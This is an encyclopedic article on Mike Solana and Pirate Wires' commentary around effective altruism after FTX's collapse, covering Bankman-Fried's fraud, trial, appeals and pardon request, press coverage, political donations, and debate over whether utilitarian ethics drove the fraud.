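# Mike Solana's critique of effective altruism after the collapse of FTX

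## Solana, effective altruism and the fall of FTX

Mike Solana is an American writer and conservative commentator who founded and edits the online publication Pirate Wires. He is also chief marketing officer of Founders Fund, a San Francisco venture capital firm. In November 2023 he published a long attack on effective altruism, a philosophy and movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good. The movement's worst scandal had begun a year earlier, in November 2022, when FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange run by its most famous donor, Sam Bankman-Fried, collapsed with billions of dollars in customers' money missing.

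### Solana and his publication

Solana graduated from Boston University in 2007 with a degree in English. He was a libertarian in high school and again after a Marxist phase in college. He disliked gloomy thinking about technology long before he quarreled with effective altruists. In 2014, the year he published a science fiction novel, he wrote an essay for Wired titled *Stop Writing Dystopian Sci-Fi—It's Making Us All Fear Technology*. He later founded Hereticon, a conference hosted by Founders Fund for ideas outside the mainstream. The invitation to its 2024 edition, the "Apocalypse Ball", included a joke that guests who weren't trying to destroy the world might not be trying hard enough.

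Pirate Wires began as a newsletter in 2020, shortly after Solana started a podcast called Problematic. Founders Fund and its co-founder Peter Thiel paid for it at first. It has since hired several editors and grown into a media company with more than 100,000 subscribers. It covers technology, politics and culture, and writes often about the failings of San Francisco's government. Its readers come largely from what people now call the tech right. Christopher Beam, who profiled Solana for The Atlantic in October 2024, called the site a "must-read among Silicon Valley's anti-woke crowd". Beam also raised the question of whether Silicon Valley money had too much influence on it. Solana answered that the company is fully independent.

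His job does give him a stake in the disputes that follow, though a larger one in AI than in FTX. Founders Fund was an early investor in DeepMind, the AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014, and it reportedly bought shares in OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in 2023. It has also put very large sums into Anduril, which builds autonomous weapons. With these holdings, the firm stands to lose money if governments slow AI development, as some effective altruists want.

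The firm's cryptocurrency investments include Polymarket, a betting market that runs on crypto, and Pudgy Penguins, a maker of digital collectibles. It also held bitcoin for years and sold most of it in early 2022, before the crash. FTX is not among the investments the firm is known for. Solana's employer therefore had little to lose directly when the exchange failed, though it had some reason to prefer explanations that did not blame cryptocurrency itself.

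Pirate Wires has disclosed a conflict of this kind at least once. In December 2024 it reported that employees of Kalshi, a rival of Polymarket, were secretly paying social media personalities to accuse Polymarket's chief executive of crimes, and it told readers that Polymarket was one of its advertisers. Such conflicts are a reason to check Solana's factual claims, as one would check those of an effective altruist whose salary comes from a donor to the cause, but they do not make his arguments wrong.

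### What effective altruists believe

The basic method is a comparison, and it is easiest to follow with numbers. The ones here are round figures chosen for illustration.

Suppose a donor gives $50,000 to a charity that hands out insecticide-treated mosquito nets at $5 each, including delivery. The gift buys 10,000 nets, and 2,500 children under five sleep under them for the two years they last. If malaria would otherwise kill four in every thousand of these children each year, 20 would die over the two years. If the nets prevent half of those deaths, the gift saves ten lives, at $5,000 each. A second charity pays for hospital treatment in a rich country and saves one life for every $500,000 it spends. The same gift to that charity would save a tenth of a life on average.

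Both charities do good, and a donor guided by sympathy or a good brochure might well choose the second. An effective altruist says the hundredfold difference should decide the choice, because distance doesn't make the children's lives worth less. The $5,000 figure is realistic. GiveWell, a charity evaluator close to the movement, estimates that its best charities can save a life for a few thousand dollars.

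The same reasoning can be applied to choosing a career. **Earning to give** means taking a highly paid job in order to donate much of the income. At the price above, a trader who donates $100,000 a year saves twenty lives a year. The argument also depends on who would otherwise take each job. If a capable graduate turns down a job at a charity, another capable applicant will probably take it, and the charity loses little. But whoever takes the trading job in the graduate's place will probably keep the money. Most of the trader's donation is therefore money that would not otherwise have been given, while the charity worker may add little.

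Effective altruism took shape in Oxford around 2010, and its early work was mostly about global poverty. Over the next decade, a growing share of its money and talent went to reducing **existential risk**, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. These risks include engineered pandemics, but advanced AI that escapes human control became the movement's leading concern.

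The same kind of arithmetic applies to extinction risk. With eight billion people alive, a $10 million research grant that lowered the chance of human extinction by one in a million would save 8,000 lives in expectation. That is $1,250 a life, a quarter of the cost of saving one with nets. If the calculation also includes the people who would be born in later centuries if humanity survives, the grant does far more good per dollar than almost anything else.

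But the evidence behind the two calculations is very different. Researchers can give nets to some villages and not to others, and count the deaths. Nobody can run a trial on a one-in-a-million change in the odds of extinction, so that figure is a judgement, and the conclusion depends on it. Many people who admire the work on nets disagree with the movement here. The shift to new causes also changed who had influence in the movement, because those causes depended on a few very rich donors. The largest was Open Philanthropy, and for a short time Bankman-Fried looked like the second largest. Open Philanthropy is a grant-maker financed mainly by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna.

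### The rise and fall of FTX

In the early 2010s William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and one of the movement's founders, had lunch with Bankman-Fried, then a physics student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Bankman-Fried, a vegan, was thinking of working for animal welfare. MacAskill suggested earning to give. Bankman-Fried took the advice, joined Jane Street, a Wall Street trading firm, and gave away a large share of his pay.

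He left in 2017, worked briefly for the Centre for Effective Altruism, and that autumn founded Alameda Research, a cryptocurrency trading firm. Its first big success came from buying bitcoin in the United States and selling it in Japan, where the price was noticeably higher. In 2019 he and his colleagues opened FTX, an exchange where customers could deposit money and trade. It moved from Hong Kong to the Bahamas, advertised during the Super Bowl, and in January 2022 reached a valuation of $32 billion. The FTX Future Fund, a grant-making body paid for by Bankman-Fried and other FTX executives, launched a month later. It supported work on the long-term future, including AI safety, and MacAskill advised it. By the autumn it had committed well over $100 million.

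As an exchange, FTX was supposed to hold its customers' deposits, but it let Alameda draw on them. Its software exempted Alameda from the rule that closed out other traders when their losses grew too large, and let the firm's account run billions of dollars below zero. Some customers' dollars went into bank accounts that Alameda controlled and never reached FTX. Alameda spent the money on investments and on repaying its lenders. It relied heavily on FTT, a token that FTX had created, to secure its loans, so the collateral had value only as long as people trusted FTX.

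That trust collapsed in nine days. On 2 November 2022 the news site CoinDesk published details of Alameda's balance sheet, which showed how much of it was FTT. On 6 November Changpeng Zhao, head of the rival exchange Binance, announced that he would sell his company's FTT. The price fell, and customers withdrew about $6 billion in three days. FTX stopped paying out withdrawals on 8 November. Binance agreed to buy it and backed out a day later. The staff of the Future Fund resigned on 10 November, leaving many grantees unsure whether they would be paid or would have to return money they had already received. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November.

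At sentencing, the judge put the losses at about $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors and $1.3 billion for lenders, according to Neumeister (2026), in *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction*. These total $11 billion, the amount the court ordered Bankman-Fried to forfeit.

### The criminal case

Bankman-Fried pleaded not guilty. Three of his four closest deputies pleaded guilty and testified that he had told them to take customer deposits to cover shortfalls at Alameda (Protos, *Sam Bankman-Fried needs favor from Trump after failed appeal*). In November 2023 a federal jury in New York convicted him on all seven counts, which covered wire fraud, securities fraud, commodities fraud and money laundering (Washington Examiner, *Appeals court upholds fraud conviction of Sam Bankman-Fried*, 2026). Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in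 March 2024 and said he had repeatedly committed perjury on the witness stand.

Since then he has defended himself largely by claiming that FTX was solvent and that its customers lost nothing in the end. This defence has some basis, because FTX had bought a stake in Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude. The writer Molly White notes that the stake became lucrative after the collapse and substantially helped to repay customers. But the bankruptcy plan values each claim at prices on the day FTX filed. A customer who had deposited one bitcoin gets its value in November 2022, about $17,000, plus interest. Bitcoin has since traded at several times that price, so a customer who wanted the coin back has good reason to feel short-changed.

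The claim fails in law for a different reason. In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court held that a person commits fraud by using a material falsehood to trick a victim into a deal, even without meaning to cause the victim a loss. On that reading, it does not matter whether Bankman-Fried's investments would eventually have covered the shortfall, because he told customers that their money was safe while he was spending it.

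The appeals court in Manhattan took this view on 12 June 2026. It rejected Bankman-Fried's complaint that Kaplan had unfairly limited the evidence he could present, and Neumeister quotes its finding that Bankman-Fried had used FTX "as his own personal piggy bank". Kaplan had already denied a separate request for a new trial, which Bankman-Fried drafted himself. According to Bloomberg's *Sam Bankman-Fried’s Motion for New Trial Rejected by US Judge* (2026), Bankman-Fried tried to withdraw the request before the ruling, saying Kaplan would not be fair, but Kaplan did not allow it.

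On 10 September 2026, Bankman-Fried asked the Supreme Court to take the case. According to Law360's *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction*, he asks whether evidence of victims' losses belongs in a trial where the prosecution does not have to prove any loss, and whether the $11 billion forfeiture is an unconstitutional fine. In a CNN story excerpted in Slashdot's *Sam Bankman-Fried, Former Crypto Billionaire, Appeals His Conviction* (2026), his lawyer Jeffrey Fisher argues that prosecutors told the jury about losses while the defence could not show there were none. No news of a decision had surfaced by early December 2026, so the petition was apparently still pending. The Supreme Court rejects the great majority of such petitions.

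Bankman-Fried has also applied for a pardon from President Trump. The Justice Department's website listed his application by early June 2026, as reported in The Straits Times' *Convicted FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried seeking Trump pardon* (2026). Hoffman (2026), in *Bankman-Fried Petitions for Pardon To Overturn ‘Captain Ahab’ Judge*, points out that the category Bankman-Fried chose takes effect only after a prisoner has served the sentence, so it would not shorten his time in prison. Protos adds that Trump and the White House had publicly declined Bankman-Fried's requests, despite a social media campaign in which he praised Trump's policies. Bankman-Fried's projected release date is in 2044.

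### The record of Solana's critique

The core of the record is two unconnected essays. Brandon Gorrell wrote one of them, about FTX, which Pirate Wires published in November 2022. Its surviving text does not mention effective altruism. Solana ran the publication and shares responsibility for printing the piece, but the argument is Gorrell's.

Solana's own essay on effective altruism came out a year later, in the same month that Bankman-Fried was convicted of fraud. The essay is about effective altruists in AI safety and mentions neither FTX nor Bankman-Fried. The omission is surprising, because Bankman-Fried was the movement's best-known donor and his conviction gave critics an obvious way to embarrass it.

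"After the collapse of FTX" therefore refers only to when Solana wrote, not to his reasons. No known text of his argues that the movement's ethics led to the fraud, though many other people have argued this and some readers may assume that he did too.

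## What Pirate Wires said about the press and political money

No statement by Solana about Bankman-Fried from November 2022 to October 2023 has turned up, though his X posts and podcasts from 2023 may contain one. He did criticise the press in that period. In his mid-December 2022 essay *The Fifth Estate*, he argued that American news outlets had merged into a few giants that shared one outlook and served the powerful instead of criticising them. He also argued that technology companies enforced the press's story during the Covid-19 pandemic.

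His main evidence was the Twitter Files, internal documents that Elon Musk had let a few journalists see after buying Twitter. Solana took them as proof that the company's moderators had suppressed conservative opinion, and he accused most of the press of playing the story down for political reasons. He also listed blockchain, the technology behind cryptocurrency, among the technologies that would soon threaten the big technology companies. He didn't mention effective altruism or FTX, which had gone bankrupt a month earlier.

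The only trace of Solana discussing Bankman-Fried is the listing for a later episode of the publication's podcast. MyPodcastData's *Pirate Wires* dates the episode to 10 May 2024 and names Solana, Gorrell and their colleague Sanjana Friedman as the speakers. About twelve minutes covered the repayment of FTX's customers and villains in technology and finance, under a joking heading that said Bankman-Fried had died for our sins. The listing doesn't show who held which view.

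### Gorrell's "Twitter vs. the Cathedral"

Pirate Wires published its essay on the collapse, "Twitter vs. the Cathedral" (Gorrell, 2022), on 20 November. The cathedral is the writer Curtis Yarvin's name for the press, universities and allied institutions, seen as one body that sets acceptable opinion. Gorrell set a crowd of amateurs on Twitter against it and closely followed one of them, an anonymous account called Autism Capital.

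In early November, whoever ran the account noticed a Binance transaction that looked like an attack on FTX. When Zhao went public on 6 November, they posted jokes about the fight and seemed to side with Bankman-Fried. As the news got worse, they changed their tone and told followers to withdraw their money from every exchange immediately. Then they asked followers for inside information. According to Gorrell, this led to a series of scoops about Bankman-Fried and his companies, and crypto Twitter as a whole broke "nearly every aspect" of the story.

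Other accounts tracked the money on the blockchain, a public ledger where anyone can watch tokens move between addresses, even without knowing who owns the addresses. On 11 November, the day of the bankruptcy filing, they saw very large balances leave FTX and collect in a single wallet. Gorrell put the theft at around $300 million. FTX seemed to be calling it a hack, and he thought it might have been an inside job.

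Solana saw the collapse as "total war" between citizen journalists and "an amoral, ideologically motivated media backed by the cathedral", which he believed wanted to control information whatever the consequences. But he also credited several established publications with scoops. The Wall Street Journal had reported that FTX executives may have known Alameda was using customers' money. The Financial Times had revealed that the hedge fund Galois Capital had $100 million stuck on the exchange, and Fortune had estimated that FTX spent $75 million on property in the Bahamas in 2022.

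There are two claims to test, and either could be true without the other. The first is that outsiders on Twitter did more than professional reporters to expose FTX. The second is that the press went easy on Bankman-Fried because of its politics.

### Who exposed FTX

The report that set off the run on FTX came from a newsroom, CoinDesk. Ian Allison wrote it, according to a reading list from the podcast Clearer Thinking, and it appeared four days before the tweets Gorrell begins with.

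Pirate Wires partly acknowledged this. An unsigned introduction to the essay credited "extremely niche publications close to the source" as well as Twitter, and CoinDesk, which covers cryptocurrency, fits that description. But Roberts (2023), in *Crypto Twitter, mainstream media, and who really exposed FTX*, pointed out that a Wall Street Journal veteran ran CoinDesk and that it operated like a traditional outlet. He also called the Journal and Bloomberg key to exposing Bankman-Fried, and noted that Autism Capital had repeatedly posted false reports and then deleted them. Roberts edits Fortune's crypto coverage and was defending his own trade, but the date of Allison's article doesn't depend on his account.

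Blockchain analysts were also limited in what they could have found. They could see tokens leave an exchange, but not FTX's internal accounts, where the company recorded what it owed each customer, or the bank accounts through which customers' dollars had reached Alameda. Most of the fraud was in those accounts, and finding it took documents and people willing to talk. The Financial Times, for instance, obtained a spreadsheet showing that FTX had less than $1 billion in assets it could sell quickly, against $9 billion in liabilities. The blogger Althouse (2022) quoted the report on 13 November. The spreadsheet also contained Bankman-Fried's regret about a "poorly labeled" internal account.

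Professional journalists kept up with the amateurs even on the theft of 11 November, which was well suited to the amateurs' methods. CoinDesk reported the same day that more than $600 million had flowed out of the exchange, twice the figure Gorrell gave nine days later.

The rest of his claim still has some value. Anonymous accounts were fast, they warned people to withdraw their money while some still could, and professional reporters had to take them seriously. Many other writers made the same point. Berenson's *Citizen reporting beats legacy media on a crucial, complex story (yet again)* made nearly the same argument as Gorrell and contrasted the coverage of FTX with the New York Times's aggressive reporting on the fraudster Bernie Madoff, to which Berenson had contributed as a Times reporter.

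The Washington Post also made the case in January 2023, when its columnist Taylor Lorenz wrote that influencers had covered FTX better than traditional media. This was the article Roberts set out to rebut. Few papers belong more clearly to the cathedral than the Post, and it would hardly have published the article if the cathedral were trying to control the story.

### Flattering profiles and grants to newsrooms

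The charge that the press went easy on Bankman-Fried is better supported. Before the collapse, many journalists plainly admired him. In an article for the left-wing media watchdog FAIR, reposted by Transcend, Paul (2022) complained that reporters had celebrated him instead of scrutinising him, citing a May 2022 New York Times profile headlined "A Crypto Emperor's Vision: No Pants, His Rules". Tablet recalled that the television host Jim Cramer had compared Bankman-Fried to the banker J. P. Morgan. In Newcomer's *SBF in Shambles (w/Teddy Schleifer)* (2022), a podcast episode released five days before Gorrell's essay, the hosts observed that he had escaped much of the scepticism that Binance had faced.

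Some coverage of Bankman-Fried remained sympathetic after FTX collapsed. In mid-November the New York Times published a long article based on an interview with him, which readers on Twitter called a puff piece. Matt Novak of Gizmodo, quoted in Pixel Envy's *New York Times Runs Bizarre Softball Article on FTX’s Sam Bankman-Fried*, complained of its "gauzy lens". Soave (2022), in *Did Sam Bankman-Fried's Millions Buy the Media's Loyalty?*, objected that the paper had let Bankman-Fried judge his own conduct and say that he had expanded too fast and missed warning signs. Soave added that the Washington Post had concentrated on the pandemic research that would lose its funding. On 26 December the Times published an article about lingering sympathy for Bankman-Fried in the Bahamas, which drew a scathing response in the Revolving Door Project's *New York Times Uses Bahamian Third Person*.

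It is harder to show that politics was the cause. FAIR and the Revolving Door Project, which criticise the press from the left, made much the same complaint as Soave's libertarian magazine, Reason. Partisan sympathy may have played some part, but a young billionaire who talked freely to reporters and promised to give his fortune away would probably have had good press whatever his party. Lessin, who wrote *The Press Failure That Led to FTX*, founded The Information, a technology news site whose readers include many of the investors FTX had impressed.

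The Times's coverage was not uniformly soft, either. On 13 November, a week before Pirate Wires published an essay that left out effective altruism, the paper ran an article by Nicholas Kulish on how the collapse had cast a pall over the movement.

Bankman-Fried had also given money to news organisations. Soave, relying partly on the reporter Teddy Schleifer, lists Vox, Semafor, ProPublica, The Intercept and the Law and Justice Journalism Project among the recipients. The Intercept was to get $3.25 million and had received $500,000 when FTX failed. ProPublica was partway through receiving $5 million for reporting on the origins of Covid-19 and on preventing pandemics. Soave wonders whether Bankman-Fried thought he was buying goodwill.

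If Bankman-Fried was trying to buy favorable coverage, he had little success. The Times and the Post, which Soave criticizes for soft coverage, had taken no money from him. Vox had, and it published the private messages in which he agreed that his talk of ethics was largely a front. But these are only a few cases, and they all date from after the collapse, when newsrooms had good reason to distance themselves from him. Before then, a grant could have discouraged an editor from assigning an investigation of FTX without leaving any evidence.

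### The political money

Gorrell treated Bankman-Fried's political giving as a further sign of his closeness to power. Gorrell wrote that Bankman-Fried gave $5.2 million to Joe Biden's presidential campaign in 2020, was the second-biggest donor to Democrats in 2022, and was possibly planning to spend up to $1 billion on the 2024 election. Soave confirms the ranking, naming George Soros as the only larger Democratic donor of that cycle. But nearly all of the $5.2 million must have gone to outside groups and party committees that supported Biden, because the law at the time let an individual give a candidate's campaign only $2,800 per election.

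The donations most relevant to effective altruism went to Carrick Flynn, a little-known candidate in Oregon's 2022 Democratic primary for a new seat in Congress. Flynn had worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre closely tied to the movement. A political action committee set up by Bankman-Fried spent $11 million supporting him, according to MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism*. Flynn had grown up in Oregon but had voted in only two of the previous thirty elections. His platform prioritised economic growth and preparing for pandemics and other disasters. The television advertisements made locals suspicious, and one called him "Mr. Creepy Funds". He lost to Andrea Salinas, a more experienced politician.

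Bankman-Fried also gave to Republicans in secret. In an interview with the YouTuber Tiffany Fong released at the end of November 2022, he claimed to have given them about as much as he gave Democrats, through channels that kept his name out of the records. He said he did this because reporters were liberal and would have made a fuss. This gives Gorrell some support, because a donor with excellent access to the press believed it would punish him for giving to the right. But it also weakens the picture of Bankman-Fried as a loyal Democrat, and Gorrell could not have known about it when he wrote.

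There is no reliable total for the Republican money, and Bankman-Fried's own account is not very trustworthy. In February 2023, according to Fortune, the Justice Department alleged that he and a group of straw donors, people who give someone else's money under their own names, had made tens of millions of dollars in illegal contributions. Ryan Salame, an FTX executive who had been among the largest Republican donors of 2022, pleaded guilty that September to conspiring to make such contributions. Prosecutors dropped the campaign finance charge against Bankman-Fried because the Bahamas had not agreed to extradite him for it.

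A different story spread on Twitter in the same weeks, claiming that FTX had laundered money for the Democratic Party. It relied on links between Bankman-Fried's relatives and associates, the World Economic Forum and party figures. Hetzner (2022), in *Musk has been leaning increasingly Republican*, called the claims vague and tenuous. On 14 November, Musk called the story "a question worth asking". Media Matters recorded that he also said there would be no investigation because Bankman-Fried was a major Democratic donor. Federal prosecutors charged Bankman-Fried a month later, under a Democratic president.

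Nobody has produced evidence for the laundering story, in which Democrats used FTX to disguise their own money. The story is easy to confuse with the criminal case because a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of conspiring to launder money, but that charge concerned the proceeds of his own fraud. He stole from customers and gave some of the money to politicians, and nobody has shown that they knew where it came from. Gorrell did not repeat the laundering story and wrote only that the collapse raised questions about Bankman-Fried's relations with institutions of power.

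### The movement's share

How much responsibility effective altruism bears for this spending depends on which spending is meant. The strongest case for holding the movement responsible is Flynn's campaign. He came from one of the movement's institutions and ran on its concerns, and MIT Technology Review called him its first political candidate. Bankman-Fried's spending was based on ideas that effective altruists had promoted for years.

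Guarding Against Pandemics, a lobbying group with its own political action committee, is a similar case. It worked on pandemic prevention, one of the movement's main causes, but Bankman-Fried's younger brother Gabriel directed it. Much of the $35 million on its books was stolen customer money, according to Akarinohon's *Sam Bankman Fried*.

The rest looks much more like one rich man's politics. Supporting Biden was ordinary for a wealthy Democrat. The secret Republican donations make more sense as a businessman's attempt to win friends in both parties while Congress was deciding how to regulate cryptocurrency. Effective altruism has no membership rolls or central treasury, and no evidence has surfaced that its organisations approved these gifts or knew about the hidden ones.

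Nobody has published a reliable breakdown of the total, and adding the figures for Flynn and the pandemic group could count the same money twice, because it may have passed through more than one committee. Based on the known amounts, Bankman-Fried spent about twice as much on Flynn, an obscure effective altruist in Oregon, as he had on electing a president. Even in that race, he controlled the committee's money, and effective altruists who thought the campaign was a mistake had no say in whether to run it.

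## Whether effective altruism's ethics led to the fraud

The journalist David Morris has argued in a book that effective altruism taught Bankman-Fried to steal, and Moskovitz, the movement's largest donor, came close to saying so within days of the bankruptcy. Solana isn't known to have made that accusation, and no defender of the movement is known to have answered him by name about FTX.

Critics make three different claims, and each needs its own evidence. The strongest is that effective altruism's ideas caused the fraud. A weaker claim is that those ideas failed to restrain Sam Bankman-Fried. Other critics, including some inside the movement, say that effective altruists gave him a good reputation, which helped him win trust he didn't deserve.

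### The case for stealing

The reasoning starts from utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall. Effective altruists needn't accept it, but Bankman-Fried did. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (2022), he agreed with the economist Tyler Cowen that he was a fairly pure utilitarian in the tradition of the philosopher Jeremy Bentham. A strict utilitarian considers theft wrong only when it leads to worse results than leaving the money alone.

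The other premise is that money loses value more slowly when it is given away than when it is spent on oneself. Someone who will spend the money on herself should take a certain $1 billion over a 10% chance of $15 billion, because she will run out of things worth buying long before the first billion is gone. A donor might take the gamble, because if the fifteenth billion does as much good as the first, the gamble is worth $1.5 billion on average. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that MacAskill co-founded, called Bankman-Fried's high-risk approach to giving "totally rational" on this basis. The phrase still appears in *Clarifications on diminishing returns and risk aversion in giving*, a post that qualified the claim. Bankman-Fried told Cowen that he could see billions of dollars a year being put to very good use.

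Suppose Alameda needs cash and FTX holds billions in customer deposits. If Alameda borrows the deposits and its bets succeed, the customers get their money back without ever knowing it was borrowed, and the profit goes to charity. If the bets fail, a strict utilitarian could still say they were worth making.

Even on its own terms, the argument leaves out harms that a utilitarian has to count, both to every customer who might lose their savings and to every cause the donor is known for. A taste for risk doesn't make those harms any smaller. MacAskill gave an older objection in Clearer Thinking's *What should the Effective Altruism movement learn from the SBF / FTX scandal?* (2024). Utilitarians since at least John Stuart Mill have advised people to keep moral rules even when a calculation seems to favour breaking them, because people calculate badly, especially when they stand to gain. Eliezer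 Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, wrote a well-known essay on the point. When someone shared it on Facebook, years before FTX, Bankman-Fried commented that it was obvious.

MacAskill had said much the same on Twitter within days of the bankruptcy. He wrote that wanting to improve the world "in no way justifies fraud" and that people who think they are the exception are fooling themselves. He pointed to passages against ends-justify-the-means reasoning in his own book *What We Owe the Future* and in *The Precipice* by Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, both published before the collapse. An anonymous member of the movement who later reviewed its part in the affair agreed that such warnings were common, but found little advice that explicitly told people never to commit a crime.

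### A bet that nearly always ends in ruin

Cowen also described a double-or-nothing game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of destroying the only one, and asked Bankman-Fried whether he would play it and keep playing. Bankman-Fried had just said that a utilitarian should be risk-neutral about social welfare, which means caring only about the average outcome. He raised some caveats, such as the difficulty of knowing the odds, and then agreed to play.

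An example in dollars shows the trouble with it. A player starts with $1 million and stakes everything on each round, at Cowen's odds. The average result of one round is 0.51 × $2 million, or $1.02 million, and each further round raises the average by another 2%. But one loss wipes the player out, so the chance of having anything left after *n* rounds is 0.51ⁿ.

| Rounds | Chance of having any money left | Wealth after winning every round | Average wealth |
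|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | $2 million | $1.02 million |
| 5 | 3.5% | $32 million | $1.10 million |
| 10 | 0.12% | $1.02 billion | $1.22 million |
| 20 | 0.00014% | $1.05 trillion | $1.49 million |

After twenty rounds, the average has risen by almost half, but all the money belongs to the one player in about 700,000 who has never lost. A risk-neutral player still has no reason to stop, because the expected value of playing another round is always 2% higher than that of quitting. More cautious gamblers stake only part of their money. Under the Kelly criterion, a standard formula for sizing bets, they would stake 2% of it per round at these odds, which gives slow growth without the risk of losing everything at once.

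Cowen suggested that this policy would lead to "nonexistence". Bankman-Fried replied that it might instead lead to "an enormously valuable existence".

People accept strange conclusions in thought experiments that they would never act on, so the interview alone proves little about how Bankman-Fried ran his company. But Caroline Ellison, Alameda's former chief executive and his former girlfriend, testified that he said he would risk $10 million on a coin flip if he stood to win more than that, and that he took the same approach to business (Michigan Public, 2023). In 2021 he wanted Alameda to put $3 billion into speculative start-up investments.

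This evidence explains the size of the losses better than the theft. A risk-neutral trader who used only his own money would probably have gone broke without stealing from anyone. Betting with customers' deposits also required him to think that the rules against lying and stealing didn't apply to him.

### Ellison's testimony and the judge's view

Ellison told the jury that Bankman-Fried thought only maximising utility mattered morally, and that rules such as "don't lie" and "don't steal" had no place in that framework (Fortune, 2023). She said his view made her more willing over time to lie and steal. Katersky (2023), in *Sam Bankman-Fried didn't think rules applied to him, ex-girlfriend says*, adds that she recognised the behaviour as wrong even as she came to accept it.

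Ellison's account is the best evidence that ideas contributed to the crime. She had pleaded guilty and had reason to shift blame, but she was describing views that Bankman-Fried had largely stated in public. However, she spoke about utilitarianism, not effective altruism. BNN Bloomberg (2023) noted only that utilitarianism resembles some of the arguments behind effective altruism.

At the sentencing, Bankman-Fried's lawyer, Marc Mukasey, argued that his client made decisions with "math in his head" and not with malice. The prosecutor replied that Bankman-Fried would therefore do it again whenever the maths seemed to justify it, according to Axios' *It haunts me every day* (2024). Judge Kaplan recalled Ellison's testimony that Bankman-Fried would flip a coin that might destroy the world, as long as the other side made it twice as good. In Kaplan's view, he had treated his companies the same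 way, weighing the risk of getting caught against the likely gains: "That was the game" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2024). Cowen's *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization* (2024) places the judge's words alongside the old interview.

But Kaplan did not think Bankman-Fried's goal was altruistic. Fortune (2024) reported him saying that Bankman-Fried had wanted great political influence, and The Nation's *Sam Bankman-Fried’s Hallucinations of Grandeur* quotes his conclusion that "the goal was power and influence". If Kaplan was right, Bankman-Fried used the expected-value calculations that the movement favours for his own ends, as any embezzler could. Kaplan said that "expected value" was just another name for cost-benefit analysis.

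### Morris's book and Moskovitz's question

Morris, a financial journalist who covered the collapse early, argues in *Stealing the Future* (2025) that the movement led Bankman-Fried to believe that the ends justify the means, and that this belief drove the fraud more than greed or negligence did. His publisher, Repeater Books, calls Bankman-Fried the "logical outcome" of the movement's ethics, though it also blames Silicon Valley's incentives.

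Beck (2026) reviewed Morris's book for the legal site Lawfare in *Sam Bankman-Fried and the Lies We Tell Ourselves* and found its thesis important but unproven. In Beck's view, Morris's strongest evidence is the 20-minute speech that Bankman-Fried gave at his sentencing, in which he insisted that FTX would have survived if nobody had leaked the balance sheet. That is thin evidence, because by saying his company was sound he was denying that he did much harm, and swindlers with no philosophy do that too. Beck offers other explanations, including a gambler's temperament, and points out that Elizabeth Holmes committed her fraud at the blood-testing company Theranos without being an effective altruist.

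Effective altruists can hardly have taught Bankman-Fried utilitarianism, because he already believed in it. In his newsletter essay *"Earn to Give" and the Ethics of Mediocrity*, Morris writes that Bankman-Fried had absorbed it all his life, especially from his mother, the Stanford law professor Barbara Fried. MacAskill remembers him saying at their first lunch that he had grown up in a consequentialist household, one that judged acts by their results. Fried wrote in a 2020 book that both her sons had become "take-no-prisoners utilitarians". Effective altruists did introduce him to earning to give, but many other people have followed that advice without stealing.

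Moskovitz was less certain than Morris. He tweeted that effective altruism had either encouraged the misconduct or "provided a convenient rationalization", and that either was bad. Beaty and Gamboa (2022) reported the tweet for the Associated Press in *Facebook co-founder blames Sam Bankman-Fried’s ‘effective altruism’ mindset for FTX troubles*. If the ideas encouraged Bankman-Fried, he might have stayed honest without them, but if they only gave him an excuse, he could probably have found another. Moskovitz also compared him to a rogue trader who keeps doubling down to save his wealth and reputation, which suggests that he acted more from panic than from philosophy.

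### Whether he calculated at all

MacAskill spent much of the next year trying to work out what had happened. When FTX fell, he half expected the trial to turn up a spreadsheet weighing the costs and benefits of fraud, but none appeared. He came to favour the explanation in *Why They Do It*, a study of white-collar criminals by Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School. Soltes found that executives who commit fraud seldom plan it carefully. They slip into it gradually while the people around them praise them, and their victims are distant, so they don't feel the revulsion that would stop them from hitting someone. MacAskill thinks this fits Bankman-Fried, whom success had made arrogant and who had no proper board to check him.

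MacAskill also argued that the fraud was a terrible bet by any utilitarian standard. This argument is weaker than it seems, because a terrible bet can look good to the person making it. The missing spreadsheet is also weak evidence, because FTX's new chief executive told the bankruptcy court that Bankman-Fried often used messaging apps that deleted his messages automatically and encouraged his staff to do the same. MacAskill did concede that the ideas might have contributed indirectly, by making Bankman-Fried careless about downsides or by letting him feel that his good works entitled him to do some wrong.

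Some defenders of effective altruism say that Bankman-Fried never believed any of it, and they can cite his messages to Vox about his ethics being largely a front. But in the same exchange he said that his earlier claim that one shouldn't do unethical things for the greater good wasn't really true. He may have been rejecting conventional moral rules rather than utilitarianism, which would support the argument that effective altruism's ethics led to the fraud. MacAskill doesn't use this defence, and told Clearer Thinking that if Bankman-Fried had been faking since his student days, it was "the most wild long con ever".

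The evidence doesn't show that effective altruism caused the fraud. It gives some support to the narrower claim that Sam Bankman-Fried's utilitarian contempt for rules made the fraud easier, but nobody has shown that he got this contempt from the movement.

### Warnings inside the movement

Effective altruism's ideas clearly failed to restrain Sam Bankman-Fried, but so did the law and ordinary morality. The criticism becomes serious only if effective altruists had a chance to act and their way of thinking hindered them.

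Effective altruism's leaders had some warning about Bankman-Fried. In April 2018 a group of senior staff left Alameda, including its co-founder Tara Mac Aulay, a former president of the Centre for Effective Altruism. She later said they quit partly over risk management and business ethics. MacAskill was in touch with several of them and heard that Bankman-Fried was reckless. By MacAskill's account, most of those he knew later decided that they had misjudged Bankman-Fried or that he had matured, and one kept most of his life savings on FTX.

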